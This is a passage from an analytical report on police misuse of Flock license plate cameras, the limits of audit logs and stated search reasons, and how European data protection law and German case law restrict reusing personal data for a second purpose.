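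Flock also changed the network after the 2025 reports. 404 Media's *Flock Removes States From National Lookup Tool* reported that Flock had stopped outside agencies from reaching cameras in California, Illinois and Virginia through national searches. Where state law requires it, Flock now blocks searches that give immigration as the reason, and since November 2025 any agency in the country has been able to turn on the same filter.

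These changes address the back door well. Border Patrol's searches in the Washington logs stopped when the pilot ended, and the later cases in Texas, Indiana, New York and San Francisco all involved an intermediary. The default setting should also prevent accidental direct sharing, but it doesn't prevent deliberate sharing, which Flock regards as the customer's right.

Flock's answer holds up less well for the past, because its own list of pilots includes one with HSI, a branch of ICE, from March 3 to May 1, 2025. A spokesperson told the Atlantic in November 2026 that Flock is the only major plate reader company without a DHS contract. *ICE Is Spiking Its Use of Flock Cameras to Apprehend Immigrants* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes that statement alongside the ACLU's Chad Marlow, who says ICE has still got thousands of searches by asking the police. In late October, about three dozen politicians complained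 to ICE's acting director about this kind of access.

A city can decide which police departments may search its cameras, but it can't control whether those departments search on behalf of immigration agents. KPRC's *Flock license plate cameras are surging in Texas* (2026) reports that Flock cameras have aided immigration enforcement even where the customer had explicitly restricted sharing with federal immigration agencies. To prevent this, a city would have to know which of several thousand agencies cooperate with ICE and stop sharing with each one that does. A Flock spokesperson told 404 Media that the company blocks immigration searches where cooperating with immigration enforcement is illegal, and elsewhere leaves the decision to customers. The filter for these searches depends on the reason the officer gives, and it doesn't apply to the hotlist, which customers have to switch off separately.

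### What happened after a search

Flock's logs leave out search results, so when an officer in Georgia runs a nationwide search for ICE, Alvin's log doesn't show whether the car had passed an Alvin school. Most of the 733,000 searches probably found nothing in Alvin, which has only eight cameras. The 620 immigration searches show that officers helping ICE could search the school cameras' records, but not that any search led agents to a parent.

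The police who own the cameras have the same problem. In KALW's *San Francisco police suspend Flock camera network access following 'improper queries'* (2026), Lew said San Francisco didn't know which of the improper searches had produced a match, so "we don't know what was actually disseminated". The agency that ran the search may have saved the results, and the University of Washington Center for Human Rights says each agency decides how long to keep them.

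Justin West, a constable in Galveston, Texas, told The 74 that his deputies had used Flock to find the locations and travel patterns of immigrants they were seeking under the county's 287(g) agreement. He said the searches in Alvin's log had led to several arrests, but did not say which cameras had helped. There is no reliable nationwide count of such arrests.

ICE's files could supply some of the missing information. The University of Washington Center for Human Rights says that license plate data often appears in them as a tool for identifying and locating people. Police search logs alone can't show how many searches ended in an arrest, however many cities release them. A researcher who also had ICE's arrest files could work that out by matching plates and dates.

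## Can stated reasons and audit logs show what a search was for?

Reporters found many of the searches made for ICE because local officers had typed "ICE" or "immigration" into the reason field, the main place where a plate reader system records a purpose. The audit logs that store these entries have exposed a great deal of misuse. But the officer writes the reason, and the software doesn't check whether it is true.

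### Who can see which log

The Have I Been Flocked? guide for activists, *How to Request Audit Logs*, describes the two logs that each Flock customer gets. The organization log records searches by the agency's own officers, with the officer's name, the plate, the reason and the case number. The network log records searches by officers outside the agency, and since December 2025 it has left out their names and the plates. Some agencies also publish a shorter log on a public web page.

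A nationwide search appears in the network logs of thousands of agencies, but in practice there are too many searches for them to review. In Flock Safety's *Setting the Record Straight* (2025), Garrett Langley, the chief executive, presented the logs as a safeguard because commanders, elected officials and residents could all review the searches. Van Pelt (2025), in *Flock Tells Customers to Disable Nationwide Lookup*, estimates that an agency in the nationwide network would have to review about 150,000 outside searches a week. Van Pelt launched the Have I Been Flocked website, which campaigns against the cameras, so its figures need checking. The 74 counted more than 733,000 searches in about a month for the school district in Alvin, Texas, or roughly 170,000 a week, which supports the estimate.

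Van Pelt has never heard of one department calling another to question a vague reason. An agency's own log is much shorter, but someone still has to read it. The Institute for Justice (2026), a public interest law firm suing Norfolk, Virginia, over its cameras, says the people responsible for auditing there are understaffed.

### What officers typed

Many stated reasons are a single word. The ACLU cites an EFF analysis of 11.4 million nationwide searches over six months, in which more than 14 percent, or about 1.6 million, gave only the word "investigation". KLCC (2025), an Oregon radio station, credits a figure of around 14 percent, possibly from the same count, to Senator Ron Wyden's staff. The Institute for Justice, a law firm, obtained separate records from Norfolk in its lawsuit. *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) reports that three entries ("cj", "stolen" and "inv") accounted for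 nearly a third of 230,000 searches over two years. One officer repeatedly typed "la la la la" without anyone noticing.

A vague reason such as "inv" doesn't show whether a search was proper, because an officer looking for a burglar's van might well type it, and an officer doing a friend a favor could too.

The more specific entries show uses that few residents would have expected. EFF found that school police in Buford, Georgia, ran more than 375 searches between January 2025 and March 2026 to check whether families lived in the district. These made up more than half of all their searches, and some covered over 5,800 networks. Police in Little Elm, Texas, entered "EMPLOYMENT" as the reason for ten searches across 6,306 networks. Officers at 26 agencies ran searches because of noise complaints. The Institute for Justice cites EFF's finding that officers in many parts of the country ran hundreds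 of searches connected with political protests from late 2024 to October 2025. In Akron, Ohio, police tracked an activist who had criticized them and entered "activist recording" as the reason.

The departments defend some of these uses. A Buford spokesperson said the district was highly sought after and had a continuing problem with residency fraud. Police in Delhi Township, Ohio, pointed out that lying on a residency form may be a felony, which would make their searches ordinary crime-fighting. That argument would be harder to make for searches on job applicants. When the cameras went up in Ridgeland, Mississippi, the then police chief told the press that they helped with cases from "theft to crimes of violence". Officers there later ran searches about school residency, employment checks and noise.

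Even a specific reason can mislead. Police in Davidson, North Carolina, gave "Employment Background" as the reason for one search. The chief told EFF that this was a poor choice of words, and that a background check had turned up a possible violation of a protective order. In a separate analysis, EFF found that more than 80 agencies had used slurs or stereotypes about Romani people as search reasons, often without mentioning a crime. Police in Fairfax County, Virginia, said their detectives had used labels already attached to the cases. EFF removed one agency from its list after learning that the word in the search reason was a person's name. None of the thousands of departments whose cameras these searches covered appears to have objected.

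The logs also record how far back each search went. Van Pelt, in *Disproportionate by Default*, reports an average of 18 days and 5 hours for all the searches in the website's archive that include this information. Langley (2026) gives Flock's own figure in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*, writing that over 90 percent of searches without a full plate are done within a week. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the archive also includes searches for a known plate. A few very long searches, such as one of 366 days about a theft from a Lowe's store, raise the archive's average too. Officers may also have chosen the period without much thought. The tool for looking up a known plate offers a short menu of periods, and van Pelt infers from the logs that its default was 30 days until mid-2025 and seven days after that. The 18-day average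 therefore doesn't show how much history officers needed.

### The Texas abortion search

The Johnson County Sheriff's Office in Texas ran the May 2025 search for a woman who "had an abortion." According to EFF, an official there ran two searches with that note, and the second covered 6,809 networks and 83,345 cameras.

Sheriff Adam King said his office was concerned only for the woman's safety, because she might have been bleeding to death. Langley wrote that her family had asked for help, that deputies had searched for her as a missing person, and that she was never under criminal investigation. But records that EFF obtained in October 2025 show that deputies had opened a "death investigation" of a "non-viable fetus", collected evidence of the abortion and asked prosecutors about charging her. The Dallas Observer reports that she had taken the medication two weeks before, and that an investigator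 at the scene documented no blood. She later made a domestic violence accusation against the man who had called the police. Prosecutors never charged her over the abortion.

The note was far more explicit than most entries, yet people argued for months over what the search was for. The case file was much better evidence, showing that the search was part of a criminal investigation, although some deputies may also have worried about her health. Nobody outside would have known to ask for the file if the log had not included the word "abortion". The ACLU expects officers to respond by writing less. It quotes a text message from an officer on a federal task force who had lost access to Flock after somebody using a colleague's account apparently entered "immigration" as a reason.

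### Filters, a menu and a shorter log

Flock first responded to the bad publicity by filtering the reasons officers typed for their searches. In June 2025 it began blocking searches of Illinois cameras if the reason contained terms for purposes that Illinois law forbids, such as immigration enforcement and abortion. It did the same in California the next month, according to an email from Flock Safety (2026) to police there. Senator Ron Wyden negotiated similar filters for Oregon, and his office presented them as protection against out-of-state searches related to abortion or immigration in *Wyden Announces Agreement by License Plate Surveillance Tech Company* (2025).

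Less than three months later, Wyden withdrew his support. Wyden (2025) told Langley that abuse of the cameras was "inevitable" and recommended that communities reconsider having them. His staff had found the filters easy to get around. Flock's chief legal officer replied that he was disappointed and disagreed that abuse was inevitable. Wyden was right about the filters. They are useful because they can stop an officer who doesn't know another state's law, but they check only the wording of the stated reason, so an officer who knows the law can reword it.

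Flock then replaced the text box with a drop-down menu of offense types, based on the FBI's categories for reporting crime. Flock dates the change to December 2025, and van Pelt dates it to January 2026. The menu makes entries easier to count and compare. Flock has also announced a setting that lets a city filter outside searches by offense type, for example accepting those about stolen cars and violent crime but not immigration. The ACLU's *Despite New Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* (2026) objects that the menu just gives officers a list of acceptable purposes to choose from, whether or not the choice is accurate. The menu also leaves less for outsiders to notice. If the Johnson County official had chosen from a menu, the log might never have mentioned abortion.

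Also in December 2025, Flock removed information from the network logs. *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data* (Van Pelt, 2025) quotes an email in which Chris Colwell, a Flock vice president, told customers that these logs would no longer include officers' names or the plates they searched. He said the change was meant to protect active investigations and keep officers safe.

The concern was real. Van Pelt's own posts mention a leaked 157-page report on an active gang murder case, and an officer who pasted a report on a fatal hit-and-run into the case number box. Publishing a plate could also alert suspects that the police are looking for them. But Flock could have removed these details from the public copies of the logs and kept them in the copies that police departments use. A city can now see that another department searched its cameras, but not who ran the search or for which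 car, so it can't tell whether one officer is looking up the same car every night.

The public logs may not be stable either. Van Pelt (2026), in *The More the Logs Change, the More the Oversight Stays the Same*, compared copies of the public logs of West Des Moines and Johnston, Iowa, that a reader downloaded on different days. Roughly 3 to 8 percent of the entries that should have matched had disappeared, with the same number of new ones in their place. For example, two searches on March 4 had different times and identification numbers a day later. Van Pelt suggests a possible innocent explanation, which is that the software assembles the log from several databases and doesn't always reach all of them. Nobody has confirmed whether the network logs change in the same way.

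### What the logs have caught

The Institute for Justice had listed 197 incidents involving police plate readers by early September 2026, including wrongful stops and misread plates as well as deliberate misuse. The firm opposes the way police use the readers. Still, its list includes dozens of officers who lost their jobs or faced charges, and the evidence against them was often their own search history.

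In April 2026 Flock introduced Audit Assistance, software that flags searches unlike an agency's usual ones. Flock said in Augusta CEO's *Flock Safety Introduces Audit Assistance* (2026) that auditing had until then been "manual, tedious, and reactive". Many cases followed in Georgia. *Flock camera abuse allegations mount after company rolls out audit tool* (Croft, 2026) reports that Savannah fired six police employees after the software identified possible misuse, and that an audit in DeKalb County led to eight suspensions. Savannah's mayor said, "The safeguards worked," but a Georgia sheriff whose audit also ended in firings told CBS News that Flock had "failed from the beginning".

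Both have a point, because the logs held the evidence long before anyone looked. An officer in Haines City, Florida, allegedly searched for his estranged wife's car more than 700 times between September 2024 and June 2026. In Jefferson Parish, Louisiana, the sheriff's office fired a deputy who had looked up his ex-fiancée's plate thousands of times over several years, but only after a reporter asked about the searches. An investigation in Berkeley, Illinois, began when someone found their own plate on Have I Been Flocked.

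Auditors and the software mostly caught these officers by spotting patterns in their searches. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Audit Assistance looks for signs such as repeated searches for one plate or bursts of searches in the middle of the night, though Flock won't disclose the full criteria. This approach works well for stalking, which takes many searches, but is much less likely to catch an officer who runs one search for ICE, because that search looks like ordinary work.

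No one knows how much misuse the software misses, either. The ACLU points out that the arrests can't show whether the software catches 95 percent of offenders or 5 percent. Flock told the Senate that it keeps no "single consolidated count of confirmed customer misuse", according to TechSpot's *Flock is finally requiring police to have a real reason* (2026). More than a third of Flock's customers had adopted Audit Assistance by August 2026, and the company is making it mandatory for police by the end of the year.

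### A purpose belongs to a plan

The computer scientists Michael Tschantz, Anupam Datta and Jeannette Wing explained why logs have this weakness in *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (2012). They wanted software that could audit compliance with rules such as one letting hospital staff use medical records for treatment but not for gossip, so they needed an exact definition of what it means for an action to be for a purpose.

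They argue that an action is for a purpose if it is part of a plan for achieving that purpose. The plan doesn't have to succeed, so a search meant to find a kidnapped child has that purpose even if it turns up nothing. An action can also further a purpose without being for it, as when an officer searching for a stolen car happens to locate a missing person. When the researchers surveyed people about short scenarios, the answers fit this account better than the rival idea that an action is for whatever purpose it furthers.

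They model planning with a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of making choices under uncertainty. It lists the situations a person may be in, the actions available in each, the probability of each result, and a score for how well each result serves the purpose. A plan assigns an action to every situation, and the best plans have the highest expected score. The researchers exclude plans with steps that could be replaced by doing nothing without lowering the score. An auditor works out the best plans for the permitted purpose and checks whether the logged actions could have come from any of them. If they couldn't, the person was not acting only for that purpose, but if they could, the audit is inconclusive because the same actions may also fit a plan for a forbidden purpose.

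Suppose an officer can't reach his wife, who has a serious medical condition, and looks up her plate for the past 24 hours to make sure she is safe. The search has a 60 percent chance of showing where her car is, calling her friends has a 20 percent chance, and he has time for only one. If success means finding the car, the search is the best first step. It is also the best first step if he is jealous and wants to know where she has gone, because the probabilities and the measure of success are the same. The log will contain the same plate, time and reason in both cases.

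More evidence could separate the two motives. An officer worried about his wife's safety would probably call a hospital or send a patrol car next, while a jealous one might drive past the address. A 30-day search also makes sense if he wants to learn her routine, but if he only needs to know where she is now, the other 29 days add nothing. By that standard, the "Welfare Checks" that the sheriff's office in Harris County, Texas, logged look odd, because van Pelt found that more than half of them went back seven days or more. But the model is based on the assumption that people choose the best available action, and a deputy in a hurry may have accepted the default search period.

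A real case in Milton, Georgia, closely resembles this example. The city fired a detective in August 2026 for running his wife's plate seven times over about two years, according to his attorney. The attorney says he did so during medical emergencies when a location app failed, and his wife has said publicly that the searches concerned her medical condition. *Seven Searches in Milton* (2026), from DeFlock The USA, a site that campaigns against the cameras, examines the logs the city released. One account with a name like the detective's ran 1,329 searches, none with a reason resembling a medical emergency or a welfare check. But nobody has confirmed that the account is his, the logs are missing about six months of the period in question, and the family hasn't released the plate number. The site concludes that the logs neither confirm his explanation nor rule it out. The attorney also confirmed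 that the detective never called dispatch or told a supervisor. This evidence from outside the logs counts somewhat against his explanation.

The formal account also shows that the wording of a rule affects what a log can prove. If a rule allows searches only for criminal investigations, a log can sometimes prove a violation, because a search may be useless for any investigation, but it can't prove compliance. If a rule forbids searches for immigration enforcement, a log can prove that an officer complied only by showing that the search would have been useless for that purpose. A log will rarely show this, because finding a car helps with almost any plan that involves finding its driver.

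### Making the logs better evidence

Auditors first need to know that nobody has changed the log, which hash chaining can show. A hash function turns any text into a short code, and changing even one character gives a completely different code. Software computes a code for each log entry and includes it in the next entry. If someone later changes the reason in entry 50, that entry's code no longer matches the one stored in entry 51.

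Whoever runs the log could recompute every later code to hide the change, so someone else has to hold a copy of the latest one. A vendor could send it to the city clerk every night, for example. If West Des Moines had received such codes, it could tell whether entries had changed or the software had failed to display some of them. The same method could ease Flock's worry about exposing investigations. The chain could cover the full entries while the public copy hides the plates, and an auditor with access could later check that the hidden details are unchanged. Since plate numbers are short enough to guess, the software would have to add a random number to each entry before computing its code, and keep that number secret. The chain can't reveal searches that the system never logged.

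An auditor can test a stated reason only by comparing the search with the case it was supposedly for. Flock has let agencies require a case number since July 2025 and will require one from all police by the end of 2026. According to the Associated Press's *Flock makes changes amid backlash over license plate reader network* (2026), the number will have to come from the department's records system. An officer can skip it in an emergency, but Flock will flag the search for review. EFF's *Flock Safety's Feature Updates Cannot Make Automated License Plate Readers Safe* (2025) objects that an officer can reuse the number of a genuine case. The ACLU adds that a case number means little to the public, who can't see the file.

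These objections apply to a system that only checks that a case number was entered. An auditor who opens the case file can see whether the case involves that car and whether it was open on the day of the search. A reused number would usually fail this test. In the formal account's terms, the case file is the closest thing to a written record of the plan. A dishonest officer could still add a note to the file afterwards, but that takes more effort and leaves another record.

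Checking the files behind every search by hand would take too long, so auditors would have to pick searches at random. If 1 percent of a department's searches are improper, a random sample of 300 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one. If an auditor checks one search in every hundred, an officer who has looked up his wife's car 700 times is almost certain to be caught, while one who ran a single search for ICE has a 1 percent chance. Random checks would also supply the figure the ACLU says is missing. If auditors found ten improper searches and Audit Assistance had flagged only two of them, the software would be missing most of the misuse.

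The auditors should come from outside the department, because a police department has reasons to avoid finding scandals among its own officers. After EFF asked Delhi Township's police about their school residency searches, the department said it would change how officers document such searches, but did not say it would stop running them.

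## Do European data protection laws stop a second use?

In the European Union, a police search of personal data needs a law that allows it, whereas an auditor who finds an odd search in an American police log has to look for a rule that forbids it. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, binding since 2009, requires anyone handling personal data to do so "for specified purposes", as Hoofnagle and colleagues explain, so judges can strike down legislation that ignores the purpose limit. But the Charter also lets legislatures restrict this right where necessary and proportionate. Most disputes about a second use are therefore about whether a law permits it and whether that law is narrow enough.

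### The compatibility test

Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR requires organizations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to process it further in ways incompatible with them. Article 6(4) sets out a test for compatibility. An organization can skip the test if the person consents to the new use, or if an EU or national law provides for it and is a necessary and proportionate way to protect interests such as public security, criminal investigation or the enforcement of civil claims. Otherwise, it must consider at least five factors: any link between the old and new purposes, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, the possible consequences for the person, and safeguards such as encryption.

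In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice applied the test to Digi, a Hungarian telecom company that had copied customer records into a test database while fixing a server fault. The Court required a concrete, logical and sufficiently close link between the two purposes, and it thought that repairing the system that served those customers could qualify. But Digi kept the copy for more than a year after the repair, which broke a separate rule on how long organizations may keep data. The Hungarian regulator had fined it about €250,000.

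Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier call the GDPR's purpose limit "rather toothless", mainly because the organization that wants to reuse the data decides for itself whether the new purpose is compatible with the original one. This test also weakens as data pass through several organizations. Scientific research and statistics are exempt from it, because the GDPR treats them as compatible with the original purpose if there are safeguards. Zuiderveen Borgesius pointed out that advertising firms could use the same exception in the directive that preceded the GDPR by describing their predictive models as statistics.

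### A car park in Cologne

Suppose a company's car park in Cologne has a camera that reads each number plate to open the barrier and charge drivers for the time they parked. These readings are personal data because the company can get a driver's name from the vehicle register if the driver doesn't pay.

An insurer suspects that a customer invented the theft of a car and asks the parking company for every read of the car's plate in March. Nothing links charging for parking with checking insurance claims, and drivers wouldn't expect an insurer to see when they parked. A plate number is not especially sensitive, but a month of visits to a car park beside a hospital could suggest an illness. The customer could lose the claim and face prosecution. Sending only the reads from the night of the alleged theft would be a safeguard, but the purposes would still be very different, so the company should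 probably refuse.

The insurer could also argue that its dispute falls under a provision of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act that lets a private company reuse data when this is necessary for a civil claim, unless the person's interests outweigh the need. Or it could ask a judge to order disclosure. In 2023 the Court of Justice considered a Swedish building dispute in which one side wanted the other's staff attendance register, which Swedish law required for tax inspections. The Court ruled that the GDPR applies even when a judge orders such evidence, and that the judge must weigh the workers' interests and consider disclosing less.

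Next, detectives investigating a robbery nearby ask for the plates of all cars that left between 2 and 3 a.m. The five factors would count against disclosure here too, but the company doesn't have to apply them. The same German act allows reuse that is necessary to prosecute crimes or avert threats to public security, again unless the person's interests outweigh it. The act doesn't force the company to cooperate, but a court can order the records seized.

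Finally, an immigration office wants to find a man it intends to deport and asks a car park operator when his car is usually there. German residence law obliges public bodies to answer such requests, so a city that runs the car park directly might have to reply. A private operator has no such duty and would need another legal ground to disclose the data. The law exempts schools, so a German school could not be made to hand over its records this way, whereas Texas school districts' cameras appeared in nationwide searches. However, staying in Germany without permission can also be a crime, so the police could request the same plate reads for a criminal investigation and, as a public body, would then have to answer the immigration office.

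When a government authority requests records, its legal powers matter far more than the five factors. Dutch courts have decided two such cases, both about people who may have driven company cars privately more than they told the tax authority. In 2014 an appeals court ordered SMSParking, which lets drivers pay for parking by phone, to give the tax authority its customers' parking records. In 2017 the Supreme Court ruled against the tax authority over images from police plate cameras, because systematically collecting records of people's movements needed a more specific legal basis than general tax powers.

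### Once the police have the records

The GDPR doesn't apply to police work on crime. The Law Enforcement Directive, which member states had to write into national law by May 2018, has its own, looser purpose limit. Under Article 4(2), the police may reuse data for another policing purpose if the law authorizes them to process it for that purpose and the processing is necessary and proportionate. The police in Cologne could therefore keep the robbery list and check it against a series of burglaries, as long as German law allowed it and the check justified the intrusion. They wouldn't have to consider whether drivers would expect this. Under Article 9, the police may use the data outside policing only if a law authorizes it, and the GDPR then applies.

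The directive treats some reuse as a change of purpose even within one case. Bulgarian prosecutors first recorded a man as a victim and later charged him over the same events. In 2022 the Court of Justice ruled that using his data to prosecute him was a new purpose, so the prosecutors had to meet both conditions.

The Court has been stricter about phone and internet records, which come under a separate privacy law. In 2023 it ruled that Lithuanian authorities could not use records obtained to fight serious crime in an inquiry into a prosecutor's misconduct in office. A legislature can't easily get around such a ruling, because the Court based it partly on the Charter.

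### Could the police lawfully collect it again?

Germany's Constitutional Court goes further than the directive. Its case law on this began in 1983, when it struck down a plan to let municipalities correct their population registers with census answers. The court derived from the constitution a right of "informational self-determination", under which people can in principle decide how others use their data.

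In April 2016, Germany's constitutional court reviewed the federal police's powers to spy on suspected terrorists and set out the test known as hypothetical re-collection. Police may reuse data for a new purpose only if the constitution would let them collect it for that purpose by comparably intrusive means. Suppose officers hide a tracker on a car to prevent a bombing and learn that the driver is committing benefit fraud. They can't use the recordings to investigate the fraud, because they could not have planted a tracker for that purpose. If the recordings point to a planned kidnapping, police can use them to investigate it. They need only a concrete lead, not the same degree of danger that justified the tracker.

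The test has two limits. It doesn't apply when an authority keeps working on the same task to protect the same interests, because the purpose hasn't changed. And because it compares collection methods, it protects data collected by intrusive means much better than data collected by mild ones. It would give little protection to the list of cars from the Cologne car park, which police could have asked for again in many other investigations.

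In December 2018, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on plate readers that police in Bavaria used to compare passing plates with wanted lists, deleting those that didn't match. Ten years earlier, the court had held that such a check did not affect a driver's rights if the system deleted the plate at once. It now held that the check did affect those rights, and allowed it only to protect interests of considerable weight and only if police deleted non-matches immediately. It also struck down checks aimed directly at illegal border crossings, because guarding the border is a federal task.

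Police in Brandenburg stored every plate their motorway cameras read, sometimes for years. This became widely known in 2019, when investigators used the records to search for a missing Berlin teenager. A regional court held the mass storage unlawful in 2022. By then the federal parliament had passed a rule that lets criminal investigators use plate readers only to check for wanted vehicles and requires them to delete all other reads immediately. Flock's system would break that rule because it keeps reads that match no wanted vehicle, whether for 30 days or for the seven days the company announced in August 2026.

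In February 2023 the court ruled on software that searches across police databases, including a system in Hesse built on products from the American company Palantir. Hypothetical re-collection could justify reusing each record, but the court held that the combined analysis needs its own justification, because joining many records can reveal things that none of them shows separately. If a law allows almost any data and any method, as the laws of Hesse and Hamburg did, police may use the software only to protect especially important interests, such as life, from a danger that is already taking concrete shape. A law that restricts the data and methods can set a lower threshold. The court voided Hamburg's law and gave Hesse until the end of September 2023 to rewrite its own, which it did. A tool like Flock's OS Investigate, which can look for suspicious patterns without a suspect, would be hard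 to justify under the stricter standard.

### Asylum seekers' fingerprints and truckers' tolls

When Eurodac, the EU's database of asylum seekers' fingerprints, began in January 2003, its only purpose was to help governments decide which member state had to handle an asylum claim. It showed whether the applicant had already claimed asylum in another member state or entered through one. A 2013 regulation opened it to police forces and to Europol, the EU's police agency, from July 2015. They could search it only in specific cases of terrorism or other serious crime, after checking their national databases. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees privacy in the EU's institutions, had objected that the need for access was unproven.

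A 2024 regulation turned Eurodac into a general migration database under rules that apply from June 12, 2026. The new rules add face images, names and identity documents, lower the minimum age from 14 to six, and include the control of irregular migration among the purposes. Authorities used to compare the fingerprints of people found living in the EU illegally without storing them, but under the new rules they keep the prints for five years. The purpose limit did not prevent any of this because EU legislators stated the new purposes openly each time.

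Germany has so far limited the use of its truck toll records to the toll. Since 2005 the system has recorded where and when trucks use the motorways. The toll act allows these records to be used only for the act's own purposes, and it expressly bars transferring, using or seizing them under any other law. A court therefore can't treat a general police power as an exception.

The ban made at least one serious case harder. From 2008 a truck driver shot at hundreds of vehicles on German motorways. Investigators could not use the toll records, so they set up their own plate readers along the routes, compared the recorded plates with phone records and arrested a man in June 2013. Jörg Ziercke, the head of the Federal Criminal Police Office, then called for access to toll data. His argument was reasonable, since the toll records might have ended the shootings sooner, but the police solved the case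 with data they had collected for the investigation.

Parliament kept the ban when it extended the toll to all federal highways in 2018 and to lighter trucks in July 2024. An ordinary vote could still repeal it. Even without a repeal, the ban could lose much of its value, because the governing parties promised in their 2025 coalition agreement to let investigators run plate readers that record every vehicle.

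### Who has been punished

Regulators punish second uses, though many of the cases are minor. In 2019, Belgium issued its first GDPR fine, €2,000, to a mayor who had sent election messages to email addresses he had from a planning matter.

In late 2021, police and prosecutors in Mainz used pandemic contact-tracing data to look for witnesses to a death, although federal law explicitly banned using the data for anything but tracing infections. Restaurants had recorded their guests with an app called Luca. After a man had a fatal fall outside one restaurant, investigators asked the health office to obtain its guest data, and both the office and the restaurant complied. The investigators then contacted 21 possible witnesses. The prosecutors later admitted that they had no legal basis and apologized, and the state's data protection commissioner opened an inquiry.

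Large fines have had little effect on Clearview AI, an American company that copied billions of photographs from the internet to build a face recognition service for police. Regulators in Italy, Greece and France fined it €20 million each in 2022, and the Dutch regulator added €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview maintains that EU law doesn't apply to it, and it ignored the French order, incurring a further penalty of €5.2 million on paper. Sweden's regulator had more success against one of Clearview's customers, the national police. It fined them 2.5 million kronor (about €250,000) in 2021 because officers had used the service without authorization.

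### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act bans indiscriminately scraping faces from the internet, as Clearview did, or from security camera footage to build or expand a face recognition database. This is a rare purpose limit that applies whatever the original purpose of the images was. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Act's prohibitions, including this one, have applied since February 2025. Another prohibition bars police from using live face recognition in public places, except to find missing people, victims of certain crimes or suspects in listed serious crimes, or to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack.

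The Act's rule on searches of recorded footage is close to a purpose limit on use. Police must get approval from a judge or an administrative authority, beforehand or within 48 hours, and keep each search to what a specific investigation strictly needs. If the authority refuses, they must stop and delete the results. The Act forbids searches with no connection to a crime, a threat or a missing person. However, police don't need approval to make a first identification of a possible suspect from facts directly linked to the offense. This exception probably covers the most common use, which is identifying a face on a shop's camera.

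That rule doesn't apply yet. It is one of the requirements for high-risk systems, which were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending regulation that postponed them entered into force on July 27 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives December 2, 2027, as the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that these include law enforcement systems. Until then, searches of recorded footage depend on national law and the Law Enforcement Directive. Even then, the biometric rules wouldn't help the drivers in Cologne, because a plate number is not biometric data.

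### The proposals to amend the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus. One change would have narrowed the definition of personal data, so that information would not count as personal for an organization that could not itself identify the person. A parking company without access to the vehicle register could then have argued that its plate reads were outside the GDPR, much as Flock argues that a read is not a record about a person.

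The member states rejected that change in the position they agreed on October 21, 2026, according to White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, had also opposed it. The July amendments to the AI Act came from the same package and are in force, but none of the proposed changes to the GDPR is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027 and will then negotiate with the member states.

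Changes to the research exception could matter more for purpose limits. Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts scientific research data guidelines and Europrivacy opinions* reports that regulators already presume, without a test, that research is compatible with the original purpose. According to Clifford Chance (2026), the Commission wants to add a definition of research to the GDPR that includes research serving a commercial interest. If the definition is loose, a company could get a second use permitted by calling it research. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from April, proposes a tighter definition that requires independence, a contribution to the public interest and results that others can verify.

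Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that the member states' position on the package would also let companies train AI on personal data where they have a legitimate interest, and that people could object. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position as a whole, in Germany's case partly because it wanted an impact assessment first. A legitimate interest gives a company a legal ground for training, but it doesn't settle whether training is compatible with the purpose the company collected the data for. A shop that trains a model on old delivery addresses would still have to pass the Article 6(4) test. Funta and Kohlenz (2026), in *Purpose Limitation and Machine Learning under the GDPR*, use a similar example and doubt that "machine learning" is specific enough to count as a purpose. They treat training, validating and applying a model as separate steps,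 any of which may change the purpose.

### A purpose that binds the model

The GDPR's purpose limit does not cover a trained model that contains no personal data. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would close that gap by binding the model to the purpose for which its training data was collected. A developer would have to trace the data's origin and assess how others might use the model, including in ways the developer never intended.

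If that assessment found a high-risk use, the model would go into a public register, and anyone who wanted to release it openly would need a regulator's decision first. The regulator could instead require "hosted access", in which the developer keeps the model on its own servers and lets approved users send it questions. This could give a clinic access to the hospital model that predicts depression from a voice while keeping insurers out.

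Many scholars object to purpose limits on large datasets because the most valuable findings are often unplanned. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier answer that their rule restricts where a model may be used, not what researchers may discover. This works for the hospital, where "medical care" is broad enough to cover an unexpected finding about strokes. It works less well for general-purpose models, whose developers train them on text that people wrote for many different reasons. Read literally, the rule would forbid most of these models, but if developers could name a purpose as broad as "answering questions", it would forbid almost nothing.

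Enforcement is also difficult because copies of an openly released model can end up anywhere, and an insurer can build one into a larger scoring system without outsiders noticing. Registration and hosted access would help with developers who cooperate, but the Clearview fines show how little a European regulator can do about a foreign company that doesn't.

The gap has also narrowed somewhat since they published their proposal in January 2024, before the AI Act's final text was available. They feared that openly released models would largely escape the Act, but the final version doesn't exempt high-risk systems for being open source. It also classifies AI that assesses risk or sets prices for life and health insurance as high-risk, so from December 2027 an insurer using the depression model would face requirements on testing, documentation and human oversight. The insurer could still use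 the model, though, because those requirements don't restrict it to the purpose the patients agreed to.

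## Does the US Constitution limit later searches of stored records?

The Fourth Amendment, which bans "unreasonable searches and seizures", is the main constitutional limit on how American police gather personal information. Judges have mostly applied it to the moment when the government obtains information. American courts have no general equivalent of hypothetical re-collection, the German test for reusing police data.

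### Why later use is mostly unregulated

The Fourth Amendment applies only if the police have carried out a "search". Otherwise, it doesn't require them to have a reason for what they do. Since Katz v. United States (1967), a search has generally included intruding on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. To carry out a search, the police usually need a warrant from a judge, who must find probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence of a crime.

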